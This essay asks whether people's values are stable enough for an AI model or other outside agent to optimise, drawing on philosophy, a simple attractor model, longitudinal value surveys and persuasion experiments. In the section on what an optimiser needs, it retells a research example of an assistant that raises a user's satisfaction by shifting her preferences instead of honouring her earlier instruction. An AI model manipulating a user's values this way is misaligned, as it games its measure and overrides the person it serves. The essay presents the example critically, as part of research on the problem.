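# Are a person's values stable enough for someone else to optimise them?

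## What would it mean for a person's values to be stable?

Much of ordinary life involves acting on someone else's values. A doctor looks for the treatment that fits the life her patient wants to lead, a government designs pensions around what old people will care about, and a software assistant orders the groceries its user would have picked. Each is an *outside agent*, meaning any person, institution or machine that acts to satisfy someone else's values. The task is fairly easy to describe if those values stay the same, or at least change in a way the agent can follow. Philosophers, psychologists and welfare economists have long asked whether they do, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have more recently run into the same question.

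Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard all that and help her order fast food. Refusing would overrule an adult about her own dinner, but complying would make her first instruction pointless, since she meant it to block just this kind of request. Carroll and colleagues ask which of her preferences, or which way of combining them, the assistant should serve. The answer depends partly on the more basic question of what, if anything, has changed in Alice.

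### Preferences, values and endorsement

A *preference* is a ranking of one option over another. Alice used to rank the salad above the burger and tonight she ranks the burger above the salad, so her preference has changed. Preferences can change for many reasons, and the assistant would receive the same order in each case. She may be tired, she may have had test results this morning that reassured her about her heart, or she may order fast food every Thursday out of habit. She may also have come to care less about a long life and more about an easy one. Only this last change would be a change in her *values*, the things she cares about for their own sake and uses to judge options, lives and outcomes.

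Carroll and colleagues' formal model does not separate these explanations. It gives the person a single "cognitive state", which includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates what happens. That is reasonable for predicting her evaluations, but too coarse for asking whether her values are stable.

Some of a person's attitudes derive from her beliefs, so they can change while her values stay the same. *Premise one* (Ammann, 2023) gives the example of someone who likes chocolates and wants a yellow box within reach because she believes there are some in it. When she learns that the box is empty, she loses interest in it. It would be odd to say that her values had changed, because she likes chocolates exactly as much as before. Her interest in the box came from a value and a false belief. A change of values in the strict sense is a change in what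 a person cares about for its own sake that isn't explained by new information about how to get it.

Someone could use this distinction to explain away every apparent change in values. In Ammann's example, Garry sets out to appreciate poetry and eventually comes to love it. One could say that he only ever valued pleasure and has found a new source of it. Ammann replies that one can always postulate a deeper, constant value behind any change, and that a theory that fits every case explains nothing. Knowing that Garry values pleasure doesn't help us predict whether he will take up jazz. In some cases, we can test the deeper-value explanation. Suppose Garry learnt that crosswords would give him more pleasure per hour. If he would then drop poetry without regret, the explanation fits him, but if he would keep reading it, he probably values poetry for itself.

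Ammann distinguishes three kinds of value change in the strict sense, which are replacing a value, adding one and refining one. Anna replaces a value when she revises her view of what animals are owed and stops eating meat, though she may simply have learnt something about what animals feel. Bob, who values courage, adds a value when he comes to value compassion as well. Clara used to think honesty meant not saying false things, and she refines that value when she decides it also rules out misleading people with true ones. Ammann also requires that the change could have gone another way. Clara, for example, could have refined her idea of honesty to make room for white lies. If only one outcome had been possible, a critic could fairly describe the change as the unfolding of a value she already had.

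People also have attitudes towards their own wants. These are the focus of a 1971 essay by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, which Watson (1982) reprinted in *Free Will* alongside his own reply. Frankfurt calls a desire to do something a first-order desire. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain desire, and a second-order volition is a desire for a certain desire to be the one that moves you to act. Frankfurt illustrates the difference between the last two with a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients, but has no wish to act on it.

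Frankfurt then compares three addicts who are equally unable to resist the drug. The unwilling addict hates his craving and wants his desire to abstain to prevail. The "wanton" addict takes the drug without caring which of his desires moves him. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would restore the craving if it faded. An observer who saw only the drug-taking could not tell them apart.

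Alice's first instruction looks like a second-order volition. She expected to want fast food, did not want that desire to decide what she ate, and asked the assistant to help her resist it. When she places her order, she may be in the unwilling addict's position, or she may have come to accept her desire for burgers. The two cases differ in *endorsement*, a person's approval, on reflection, of having a given desire or value.

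Philosophers disagree about how much authority endorsement has. One worry is that it leads to a regress. If a first-order desire gets its authority from a second-order desire, the second-order desire should presumably get its authority from a third-order one, and so on. Frankfurt answered that a decisive commitment settles the matter at every higher level at once. He later appealed to a person's satisfaction with her motives, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describes as an absence of restlessness or resistance. Watson makes a more fundamental objection, that second-order desires are simply more desires and being second-order gives them no special claim to represent the person.

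Watson starts instead from the difference between wanting a thing and valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet, but he sees no good in doing so, not even a small good that other considerations outweigh. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would set out, in a cool and honest moment, as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. He admits that crediting most people with a worked-out scheme of this kind is something of a fiction. Still, his account is closer than Frankfurt's to the sense of "value" used here. It also implies that the answer the assistant gets when it asks about a person's values depends on when it asks, because, as Watson notes, some desires colour a person's judgement only while they last. Alice may sincerely say at nine in the evening that life is short and burgers are one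 of its real goods, then regret saying so the next morning.

Neither account addresses where an attitude came from. In his introduction, Watson asks whether the citizens in the novel *Brave New World*, whom the state conditions to like their lot, might still have second-order volitions that work perfectly well. He concedes in a note that this objection applies equally to his own theory. Some philosophers therefore add a condition of "procedural independence", which *Autonomy, ethical* in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as freedom from manipulation, coercion, psychological disturbance and unacceptable social conditioning. This condition is hard to specify because everyone's reflection is shaped by their upbringing.

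### Three kinds of stability

"Stable" can mean at least three things when people apply it to values, and arguments often slide from one to another.

A person's values are stable *over time* if she holds much the same ones ten or thirty years later. They are stable *under outside influence* if it takes a lot of pressure, persuasion or change in circumstances to shift them. They are stable *under reflection* if she keeps them as she thinks them over, learns more and tries to resolve conflicts among her commitments. Philosophers call the end point of this reflection, if there is one, a *reflective equilibrium*, in which her principles fit her judgements about particular cases and no further revision seems necessary.

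A person's values can be stable in one of these ways without being stable in the others. A man who has lived for sixty years in one village among people who agree with him may have kept his values only because nobody challenged them, and a month with a persuasive nephew might change them. A woman whose family taught her that divorce is always wrong may believe it for decades and resist every argument against it, yet abandon it after one afternoon of thinking honestly about her sister's marriage. (She might still feel reluctant about divorce afterwards. Watson discusses an aversion of this sort, and counts it as a leftover of upbringing rather than a value.) Values can also survive reflection without lasting. Someone may think hard about her values at twenty-five and find them in good order, become a mother, and at forty hold quite different values that she also finds in good order on reflection.

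Alice could easily be unstable over time but stable under reflection. If her choices change from week to week, but she favours health whenever she thinks carefully, then the assistant has a stable preference to serve, although it cannot infer that preference from her latest order.

Some theories of value depend almost entirely on reflective stability. *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 2009) proposes, roughly, that values are exactly those things that people like us would tend to value under ideal conditions. This is an *idealisation*: it imagines an improved version of the person, such as one who is better informed or more coherent, and treats that version's attitudes as authoritative. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, takes a similar approach. It would have an AI do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, where those wishes agree.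 On such views, it doesn't matter that Alice wavers from day to day, provided that the ideal conditions yield one answer. If they could yield several, depending on where she started or what she thought about first, the same problem arises for her idealised values.

### A model with two resting places

A little mathematics helps to keep these ideas apart. Let *x* stand for a person's leaning between two ways of life. At −1 she is wholly committed to a settled life near her family; at +1 she is wholly committed to a career that moves her from city to city; at 0 she is evenly torn. Let *u* stand for an outside push, positive if it favours the career. Suppose her leaning changes at the rate

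dx/dt = x − x³ + u

Her *value trajectory* is the path *x* takes over time, given experience, reflection and outside influence. A *fixed point* is a value of *x* at which the rate is zero, so she stays there. With no push (*u* = 0), the rate is x(1 − x²), so the fixed points are −1, 0 and +1.

These points differ in what happens after a small disturbance. The rate is −0.171 at −0.9 and +0.231 at −1.1, so she moves back towards −1 from either side. This makes −1 an *attractor*, a state towards which nearby states move. The point +1 is also an attractor. The point 0 is not, because the rate is positive at 0.1 and negative at −0.1, so any small disturbance grows. An attractor's *basin of attraction* is the set of all starting points that lead to it. Every negative *x* is in the basin of the settled life, and every positive *x* is in the basin of the career.

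Now let an employer offer her a posting abroad, and treat it as a steady push.

| Push *u* | Lower stable state | Unstable boundary | Upper stable state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | −0.34 | +1.13 |
| 0.4 | none | none | +1.16 |

Starting from the settled life, a push of 0.3 moves her only as far as −0.79, however long it lasts, and she drifts back to −1 when it ends. A push of 0.4 is only a third larger, but she does not return when it ends. Between −1 and 0, her own tendency, x − x³, resists the push most strongly at x = −1/√3, where it equals −2/(3√3), or about −0.385. Any push above 0.385 overcomes that resistance everywhere, so the lower resting place disappears and she moves to the upper one. When the posting ends, she settles at +1, and it would take a push beyond 0.385 in the other direction to dislodge her.

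The push has to last until she has crossed 0; if it stops sooner, she slides back. Crossing takes about 17 units of time at a strength of 0.4, because she slows almost to a halt near −0.58, but only about 1.4 at a strength of 1.

The same equation shows *path dependence*, meaning that the end state depends on the order or timing of experiences as well as on their content. If she starts at −1 and receives a long push of +0.5 followed by an equally long push of −0.5, she moves to the upper state, then back, and ends at −1. If the order is reversed, she ends at +1, because the negative push leaves her in the lower state and the positive push then moves her to the upper one.

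This model is an aid to thinking and isn't based on measurements of minds. Nobody's way of life is a single number, and the equation is just one of the simplest with two stable states. A real person might have one attractor, a dozen, or none. The mathematics also doesn't determine what belongs in *u*. A long argument with an old friend could count as an outside push or as part of the person's own reflection, and people choose many of the influences on them. The online essay *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* asks whether such a basin exists around human values, and how anyone could find out.

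Even so, the model shows that values can be stable in one way but not in another. The woman at −1 is perfectly stable over time, since she would stay there indefinitely if left alone, but a push of 0.4 moves her permanently. The model also gives a concrete meaning to Ammann's condition that a real change of values could have gone another way. With a single attractor, every starting point leads to the same place, and movement towards it looks like unfolding, which an agent could follow or even anticipate. With two attractors, what happens to the person along the way can decide which values she ends up with.

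### What an optimiser needs

An *optimiser* is an agent that searches for the action that scores highest on some measure. When the measure is another person's values, the search makes sense only if those values exist, the agent can find them, and the optimising does not itself produce them.

The target may not exist, since a person at *x* = 0 has no settled leaning for anyone to satisfy. Ammann argues that people regularly meet situations so new that they have not yet formed any evaluative stance on them, and Watson allows that a person may be unable to resolve conflicts within their own standpoint. An agent that assigns such a person a precise ranking has made part of it up.

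Even if a person's values are stable, they may be hard to identify. Tiredness, good news from the doctor, habit and a change of heart all led Alice to place the same order, so the assistant can't tell her reason from the order alone. If it asks her to explain, her craving may influence her answer.

A failure of the last requirement is easy to miss because everything appears to have gone well. Carroll and colleagues continue Alice's story with an assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction. During training, it learned that soothing her worries about her health raised her satisfaction more than continually encouraging her to eat well, so it soothes her and supports her eating fast food. Alice ends up truly satisfied and endorses what the assistant did, though the Alice who gave the first instruction might have been horrified. An assistant that has to bring a person's life into line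 with *x* in the equation can change either her life or *x*, and a survey taken afterwards would show a good match in both cases.

The requirement rules out judging an outside agent's work a success because the result matches values that the agent gave the person in order to create the match. It cannot require the agent to leave her values untouched, since doctors, teachers and friends all affect them. Nor would it help to freeze her present values so that she could never revise them, which is known as *lock-in*.

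## How much do values change over a life?

Psychologists study whether values last by asking the same people the same questions again, a month to 26 years later. Most of these panel studies build on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten broad values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (care for the people around one) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature).

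Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle. Neighbours such as conformity and security tend to favour the same choices, while values on opposite sides, such as conformity and self-direction, tend to conflict. The circle's two main dimensions run from "openness to change" to "conservation" (security, conformity and tradition) and from "self-enhancement" (achievement and power) to "self-transcendence" (benevolence and universalism).

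In the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate more than fifty items, such as equality or obedience, as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my principles) to 7 (of supreme importance). In a later questionnaire, respondents read descriptions of people, such as a woman who likes surprises and wants an exciting life, and rate how similar each person is to them. Some respondents rate everything as important, so researchers usually subtract each respondent's average rating from their individual scores. The adjusted scores measure how much a respondent cares about each value compared with the others.

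These ratings are fairly close to "values" in the sense used here, but they are very broad. If Garry had loved chess before he learned to love poetry, his scores might have stayed the same. So a person can look stable on this survey even if what they would want an assistant to do for them changes a good deal.

### Keeping one's place among other people

The most common measure is *rank-order stability*, which is high if, for example, the people who cared most about security at the start still care most about it later. Researchers express it as a correlation, *r*, between people's early and later scores. It is 1 if everyone keeps the same relative position and 0 if the early scores don't help predict the later ones. Bardi, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, cite typical figures of about .90 over a month and .60 over two years for people whose lives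 had not changed much.

A correlation of .60 sounds high, but it allows a lot of reshuffling. Pick two people at random and note which of them cares more about security. If scores are normally distributed, the gap between these two people at the start and the gap at the end also correlate at *r*, and the chance that both gaps point the same way is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

For r = .60 this comes to about 70%. A coin would get 50%, so three pairs in ten have swapped places.

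Results vary between studies. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 270 Italians in their twenties three times at four-year intervals. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed a representative sample of 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, through seven surveys between 2008 and 2020. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used 18 years of data on German peace activists and their sympathisers, along with a national panel. The table also includes the adult sample from Bardi and colleagues, and its last column is calculated with the formula above.

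| Study | People | Interval | Correlation | Pairs keeping their order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vecchione and colleagues | Italians in their twenties | first 4 years | .69 | 74% |
| Vecchione and colleagues | the same people | next 4 years | .77 | 78% |
| Leijen and colleagues | Dutch population | 1 to 3 years | .53 | 68% |
| Leijen and colleagues | Dutch population | 12 years | .44 | 65% |
| Smallenbroek and colleagues | German activists, openness to change only | about 3½ years | .54 to .67 | 68 to 73% |
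| Bardi and colleagues | 135 Australian adults | 2 years | .26 to .58 | 58 to 70% |

The young Italians' positions relative to one another changed less over four years than the Dutch participants' did over one to three. This is surprising, because values are supposed to change most in early adulthood. The Dutch data are consistent with that expectation, since the average twelve-year correlation was .34 among Millennials and .47 among Baby-boomers. Differences between the samples or the questionnaires probably explain much of the gap between the Italian and Dutch results.

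Measurement error alone can lower a correlation. If a questionnaire is equally reliable on both occasions, the observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the questionnaire's reliability, where 1 means no measurement error. If nobody's values change within a month, the one-month correlation of .90 is the reliability, and the two-year correlation of .60 implies a true correlation of .67. If the reliability is instead .70, the true correlation is .86. A reliability of .70 is plausible, since the scales that Bardi and colleagues gave to one group of students had internal consistencies, a common stand-in for reliability, between .54 and .78.

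Dropout may push the figures the other way. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) reports a study that began with 7,453 Australians and had 2,875 left two years later. Those who stayed were older and had initially valued security more and stimulation less than those who left. People going through major upheaval may well be more likely to stop answering surveys.

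Even so, studies generally find that adults' values are fairly stable. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years and describe their priorities as highly stable. The one exception was conservation among women, whose stability peaked at about age 50 and then declined. *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood* (2019), a review of 25 adult samples, reports moderate to high rank-order stability even through major life transitions. Lake and colleagues find that the more important a value is to a person, the more stable it tends to be, which should encourage someone hoping to optimise another person's values.

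### Average change and change in one person

Rank-order stability doesn't measure whether everyone is moving in the same direction. If everyone in a town came to care more about security by the same amount, the correlation would still be 1. Researchers therefore also track the average importance of each value as people age.

Panels that follow the same people over time are better evidence of change than comparisons of old and young people at a single moment, because a 70-year-old and a 25-year-old also grew up in different times. Smallenbroek and colleagues analysed two German panels, one national and one of activists, mainly for people in their twenties to forties. All four groups of values shifted up to about age 40. Self-transcendence and conservation became more important and self-enhancement less so, while openness to change declined in the national panel but followed a curve among the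 activists. Leijen and colleagues found less widespread change. Most of it was among Millennials, who came to care more about benevolence, universalism, self-direction and security and less about stimulation and power. The oldest generation showed no change.

Some of these shifts are large. The Dutch growth model implies that stimulation fell by a little over half a point in twelve years for a typical Millennial woman without higher education. That is about 0.7 of the standard deviation among people of the same generation, age, sex and education.

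A flat average can also hide individual change. Average hedonism barely changed in any Dutch generation over the twelve years. But the model's estimate of how much individual trends differ implies that people's scores typically rose or fell by 0.2 points, with the rises and falls cancelling out in the average. For comparison, the typical difference between similar people at the start was under 0.4 points. An agent that relied on the average would wrongly treat hedonism as stable in many of the people it served.

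Comparing how a person ranks her own values at two dates shows how much her priorities have changed. In the Dutch panel, the average correlation between rankings made twelve years apart was .61. It was below .47 for a quarter of people, and for a few the order had nearly reversed. Part of the average correlation arises because most people put benevolence near the top and power near the bottom, so even two strangers' rankings look somewhat alike. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* separates out the distinctive part of each teenager's ranking. Over three years, stability was .66 for the whole ranking but .45 for the distinctive part, which is what an assistant would need to know about Alice.

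Bardi and colleagues found that when a value became more important to someone, its neighbours on the circle tended to rise slightly and its opposites to fall. They tested this in four samples: 811 high-school students in and around Germany, two groups of British undergraduates, and the Australian adults in the table. Their explanation is that a person who came to care more about both conformity and self-direction would feel torn whenever a boss asked her to do something objectionable, and would eventually give up one of those values.

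Because researchers subtract each person's average, a rise in some values must be offset by a fall in others. Bardi and colleagues argue that this doesn't guarantee the result, because the fall need not be in the opposing values, and that seems right. The pattern is loose, though. The circle's two dimensions accounted for only about a third of the variation in how values changed, and among students retested after three months, stimulation and hedonism moved in opposite directions although they are neighbours on the circle.

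They also asked the Australian adults about events such as bereavement or changing schools. People who had been through more upheaval changed their values more (r = .25), while age was more weakly related to change (r = −.15). But upheaval didn't predict the direction of change. Tradition was the only value that changed reliably more in people who had been through more upheaval, and it went up for some and down for others. An assistant that learned of a death in Alice's family would have reason to check whether her priorities had changed, but little basis for predicting how.

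### Lasting change or passing variation?

Someone who gives a different answer this year may have changed her mind for good or may just be having an unusual week. The sociologists Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey described two models of such changes in 2020. In the "settled dispositions" model, each person's answers vary around a fixed underlying tendency. In the "active updating" model, people make lasting changes to their views, so each new answer starts from the previous one.

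Surveying the same people three times is enough to compare the models. If people's dispositions are settled, their first and second answers should predict the third equally well, since both are noisy measures of the same disposition. If people change their views permanently, the second answer should predict the third better, and the first should add nothing once we know the second. Kiley and Vaisey applied this test to American panel data on attitudes and behaviour and found that the overall pattern was closer to settled dispositions, though some items showed lasting change.

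*Longitudinal analysis of the relation between changes in human values* (2025) found that values and attitudes are both fairly stable and change gradually, and that values influence attitudes more than the reverse.

In the Dutch surveys, the average correlation between people's values one year apart was about .54. If the whole shortfall from a perfect correlation came from lasting changes at a steady rate, the correlation would fall to .54³, or about .16, after three years and to almost zero after twelve. It was actually .53 after three years and .44 after twelve. By this rough check, most of the disagreement between one year's answers and the next cannot be lasting change.

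A simple formula fits much better:

r(t) = 0.55 × 0.982^t

where *t* is the number of years between surveys. It reproduces all seven of the Dutch averages to within about 0.01. The factor 0.55 stands for everything that doesn't last, such as careless answers, vague questions and passing moods. The factor 0.982 stands for lasting change, at just under 2% a year. After twelve years the correlation between people's underlying values would be about .80, and 80% of pairs would keep their order, compared with the 65% that the raw figure implies.

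This is only a curve fitted to averages. A curve that levelled off at a permanent floor might fit just as well, and would instead mean that people keep returning to their own level, however much time passes. On either reading, an agent that revised its estimate of a person's values after each new answer would mostly be responding to noise. It would do better to average the person's answers over several years, giving older ones gradually less weight.

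### Judgements of particular cases

An agent often needs to know what someone thinks of a specific case, and these judgments are less stable. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six dilemmas in which a character could cause one person's death to save five, and asked them to rate what the character should do on a seven-point scale. Six to eight days later, the participants rated the same dilemmas again, with the characters' names changed to make the dilemmas harder to recognise.

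The two sets of ratings correlated at .66, the same as in an earlier study by Helzer and colleagues. Within the week, 10% of people crossed the scale's midpoint on a dilemma about a footbridge, and 20% did on one about gas. Those who switched sides moved by more than three points on average, so these were not just small shifts around the midpoint.

Answers to these dilemmas were not unusually unstable, even though the dilemmas deliberately set moral concerns against each other. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that their result was in line with retests of other moral questionnaires, including some that ask about general principles. Those retests gave correlations from .44 to .82.

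People expect their own and others' moral views to stay stable. A friend can order pasta one day and pizza the next without explanation, but someone who calls capital punishment wrong on Monday and acceptable on Tuesday seems to owe one. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite experiments in which people judged leaders who had abandoned a moral stance to be hypocritical and less worthy of support.

There is about as much reshuffling in these judgements over a week as in broad values over two years. It is unlikely that a fifth of the participants acquired new values between two sittings. Some may have thought the case over and changed their minds for good reasons. Others probably hold several values that bear on the case and weigh them differently from day to day, so a single verdict from them, even a sincere one, is weak evidence of what they value.

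### How people see their own change

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson reported in 2013 that people seem to underestimate how much their values will change, so an outside agent may not be able to find out simply by asking them. In the study, as described in *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter* (Foad, Maio and Hanel, 2020), some participants said how much their values had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much theirs would change over the next ten. The first group reported more change than the second group predicted. Quoidbach and colleagues called this the "end of history illusion", because people at every stage of life seemed to think they had almost finished changing.

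The comparison doesn't prove that the predictions were too low. People may exaggerate how different they used to be, which would produce the same gap. They would also be right to expect less change than before if change slows with age, as it did in the Dutch panel. But a slowdown couldn't explain a gap between what 20-year-olds predict and what 30-year-olds remember, because both cover the same ten years of life. The best test would be to record people's predictions and measure how much they had changed ten years later. Foad and colleagues object instead that the analysis covered only the amount of change, not its direction.

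In their own first study, they asked 124 British students, with an average age of 21, to rate their past, present and future values. The students thought that both self-transcendence values, such as equality and honesty, and self-enhancement values, such as wealth and power, had grown more important to them and would continue to do so. Yet these are opposites on Schwartz's circle, and in panel studies one usually falls as the other rises. The students seem to have imagined that they would care more about nearly everything without having to trade one value off against another.

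The layout may have encouraged this, since people saw the three time points side by side and could easily draw a trend. Study 4 included older people, who showed signs of being more aware of the conflicts. Foad and colleagues also found that the values people expected to hold in the future helped to predict what they intended to do, even after allowing for their present values. But these forecasts are a poor guide to the trade-offs a person will make at 45.

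### What panel surveys can show about attractors

The equation in the previous section had two resting places, a settled life at −1 and a travelling career at +1. The settled-dispositions pattern resembles a person staying near one of them, with small disturbances that fade. We can't tell from this pattern whether she has another resting place, because nothing in an ordinary year pushes her far enough to reach it.

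Larger disturbances are more informative. Bardi and colleagues describe research in which security values rose after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and later returned to their earlier level. This seems to support a single stable state, at least within the range that values moved. But the research compared different groups of people before and after, so it doesn't show that any individual's values returned. The threat had also faded by then, so people's values may have followed their circumstances, in which case the stable state itself moves when circumstances change.

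*Value Incoherence Precedes Value Change* (Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) gives a more indirect clue. It combined thirteen samples with 7,126 children and adolescents. Those whose values fitted the circle poorly at the start, for instance because they rated opposing values as equally important, changed more afterwards. This is what we would expect if incoherent sets of values tend to shift towards coherent ones, which are more stable. But the same pattern could come from children who ticked boxes carelessly, since they would also look incoherent and give different answers next time.

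Evidence for several attractors is much harder to get from correlations. Suppose half of a population sits at −1 and half at +1, and over twelve years one person in ten in each half switches sides while everyone else stays put. The correlation between the two dates is .80. A population in which everyone only drifts a little can produce the same figure. An agent relying on twelve-year-old information would be slightly wrong about everyone in the drifting population, but in the divided one it would be right about nine people in ten and completely wrong about the tenth.

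To tell these populations apart, researchers would have to find people who began with similar values, had different experiences, and still differed in their values long after those experiences ended. They would need to measure each person's values many times before, during and well after the experiences. Most longitudinal studies of adults' values have covered between three months and three years, according to *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, and those with only two surveys cannot distinguish a lasting change in a person's values from one that is reversing.

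## How far can other people, media and machines change someone's values?

The panel studies in the previous section mostly followed people through ordinary years, so they provide little evidence about how values respond when someone tries to change them. Experiments are better suited to this because the researcher chooses the intervention and randomly assigns who receives it.

Most persuasion experiments measure *attitudes* (how far people favour or oppose something specific, such as a policy) or *beliefs* about what is true, rather than values. Someone could persuade Alice to oppose a tax on fast food, or convince her that burgers are harmless, without making her care any less about her health. Either change might alter what she asks her assistant to do, so these experiments matter to an outside agent. However, they are only indirect evidence about her values.

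### Confronting people with their own rankings

The psychologist Milton Rokeach tried to change values directly. Hollen, who worked on the same series of studies at Michigan State University, reports that Rokeach defined a value as an enduring belief that some way of behaving or state of life is preferable. Rokeach's survey asks people to rank 18 values by importance, and many students ranked freedom near the top and equality near the bottom. According to *Attitude Change and Values* (Brown, 1972), Rokeach told them this meant they valued freedom for themselves but not for others. He added that people who opposed civil rights had the widest gap between the two rankings. A student who thought of herself as fair-minded would find this uncomfortable, and she could relieve the discomfort by ranking equality higher.

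McLellan distinguished three parts of this procedure: the person's own rankings, her peers' rankings, and the experimenter's comment on the inconsistency. He randomly assigned people to one of four versions of the treatment or to a control group, and tested their values again four weeks later. By then, McLellan notes, the basic procedure had already raised people's rankings of equality and freedom. Rokeach's own follow-ups ran much longer, and he reported in 1973 that people still ranked equality higher 15 to 17 months after a single session.

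That is a remarkable result for one sitting, and unlike nearly everything else in this section, it concerns values. But the experimenter had made it clear which ranking looked bad, so students may have remembered this and given the respectable answer when they were surveyed again. Bardi and Goodwin defend asking people directly about their values because they think people know what their values are. They also count any change in a person's ratings as value change, whether or not it lasts. But people's reports about themselves can be easier to alter than this defence suggests.

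### Defending an answer one never gave

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, recruited 160 people walking through a park and gave them a survey on a clipboard. Each person rated twelve moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated statements about general principles, such as whether protecting citizens' personal integrity matters more than promoting their welfare. The rest rated statements about current issues, such as government surveillance of email.

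The clipboard was rigged so that when people turned the page, a slip of paper stuck to the back of the board and exposed reversed versions of some statements underneath. Someone who had agreed that governments should not monitor email now appeared to have agreed that they should. The experimenters then asked each person to read out and explain three answers, two of which were now reversed.

In just under half of the reversals, people either corrected the answer or claimed afterwards to have noticed something odd. Sixty-nine per cent accepted at least one of their two reversed answers. Fifty-three per cent argued for the opposite of their original view so clearly that three independent raters all agreed on which side they were taking. People missed reversals even on questions they cared about. The undetected reversals moved a rating by 4.4 points on average, and almost a third of the reversals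 of the most extreme answers went unnoticed. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better than others at noticing the reversals.

Hall and colleagues explained the trick to all participants straight away, so their experiment provides no evidence about lasting change. It measured opinions, although some of the principles come close to values. A person who cares about both privacy and safety can sincerely argue either side of the surveillance question, so she may have kept both values while producing the arguments that her apparent answer called for.

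*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such reversals last. In the study, 140 people at Lund University rated political statements from 0 to 100 on a tablet. The tablet then moved two of each person's answers to the other side of the midpoint, and the researchers delayed telling participants about the change. Half the participants only had to confirm their answers, and the others also had to give reasons for them. Everyone rated the statements again a few minutes later and once more after about a week.

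Participants accepted 52% of the altered answers as their own. For these, 73% of the new ratings a few minutes later were on the opposite side from the original answer, as were 41% after a week. For answers the tablet had not altered, the figures were 11% and 12%. Having to give reasons increased the immediate shift by nearly 10 points, so people seem to have partly persuaded themselves with their own arguments. Strandberg and colleagues found the same pattern in a second experiment with 232 people.

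The figures for accepted answers overstate the effect somewhat. People tended to accept reversals of answers they had been less confident about, and those answers were probably more likely to change anyway. It is fairer to compare all the altered answers, corrected or not, with the unaltered ones, because the experimenters chose at random which to alter. By that measure, the shift was about 13 points within minutes and just under 5 points a week later. Combining the percentages shows that about 26% of altered answers had changed sides after a week, compared with 12% of the rest, so roughly one alteration in seven produced a change of side that was still there a week later.

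Strandberg and colleagues also cite research in which people's party affiliation stayed the same for almost four decades. Both findings can be true, because in ordinary life hardly anyone shows voters a forged record of their own opinions and asks them to defend it.

### What choosing does to liking

A person's own choices may also change what she likes. In an experimental design the psychologist Jack Brehm developed in 1956, people rate a set of objects, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen object's rating usually rises and the rejected one's falls. For about fifty years, many psychologists took this as evidence that choosing changes preferences.

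Chen and Risen showed in 2010 that the same pattern can appear when preferences don't change at all. Suppose Alice rates holidays in Crete and Norway at 6 out of 10 each. She likes Crete slightly more, but her ratings vary a little from day to day. When asked to choose, she picks Crete, which is evidence of her preference but doesn't change it. When she rates both again, Crete will probably come out ahead, because the chance errors that hid the difference the first time are unlikely to recur.

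*Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* explains their solution, which is to add a control group that rates the objects twice before choosing. If this group's ratings of the objects they later choose rise between the first and second rating, choosing can't have caused the rise. The size of that rise shows how much of the usual effect is an artefact.

Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies that had avoided the artefact, with 2,191 participants in total. They found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49) and no evidence that selective publication explained it. So choosing seems to change preferences by a modest amount.

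The effect may depend on what people are choosing. *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) used lotteries for real money. Participants first chose between a target lottery and an alternative that the experimenters had randomly made either clearly better or clearly worse, so whether they took the target had nothing to do with their tastes. They then chose between the target and a new lottery, each of which had some advantage over the other. Those who had taken the target the first time were no more likely to choose it this time than those who had refused it.

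This doesn't contradict the meta-analysis. The usual explanation for choice-induced change is *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of giving up the good points of the rejected option, and an obvious first choice causes little of it. Alós-Ferrer and Granic say they asked a different question. Their result does suggest that liking changes less when the options are clear and money is at stake. Deciding which city to live in seems more like choosing a holiday than choosing a lottery.

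Researchers agree less about how long the change lasts. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes one early experiment in which it held steady for half an hour and another in which it had disappeared after 90 minutes. In *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, Sharot, Fleming and colleagues (2012) had people make hypothetical choices between holiday destinations and still found an effect on their ratings two and a half to three years later. The study had only 39 participants, all undergraduates, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Our Preferences Change to Reflect the Choices We Make*.

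### Conversations with AI systems

Research on lasting persuasion by AI grew quickly after a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in which a chatbot argued with 2,190 Americans against a conspiracy theory each of them believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later. This was a change in belief, not in values, and it may have lasted because people had learned facts that nothing in their daily lives contradicted.

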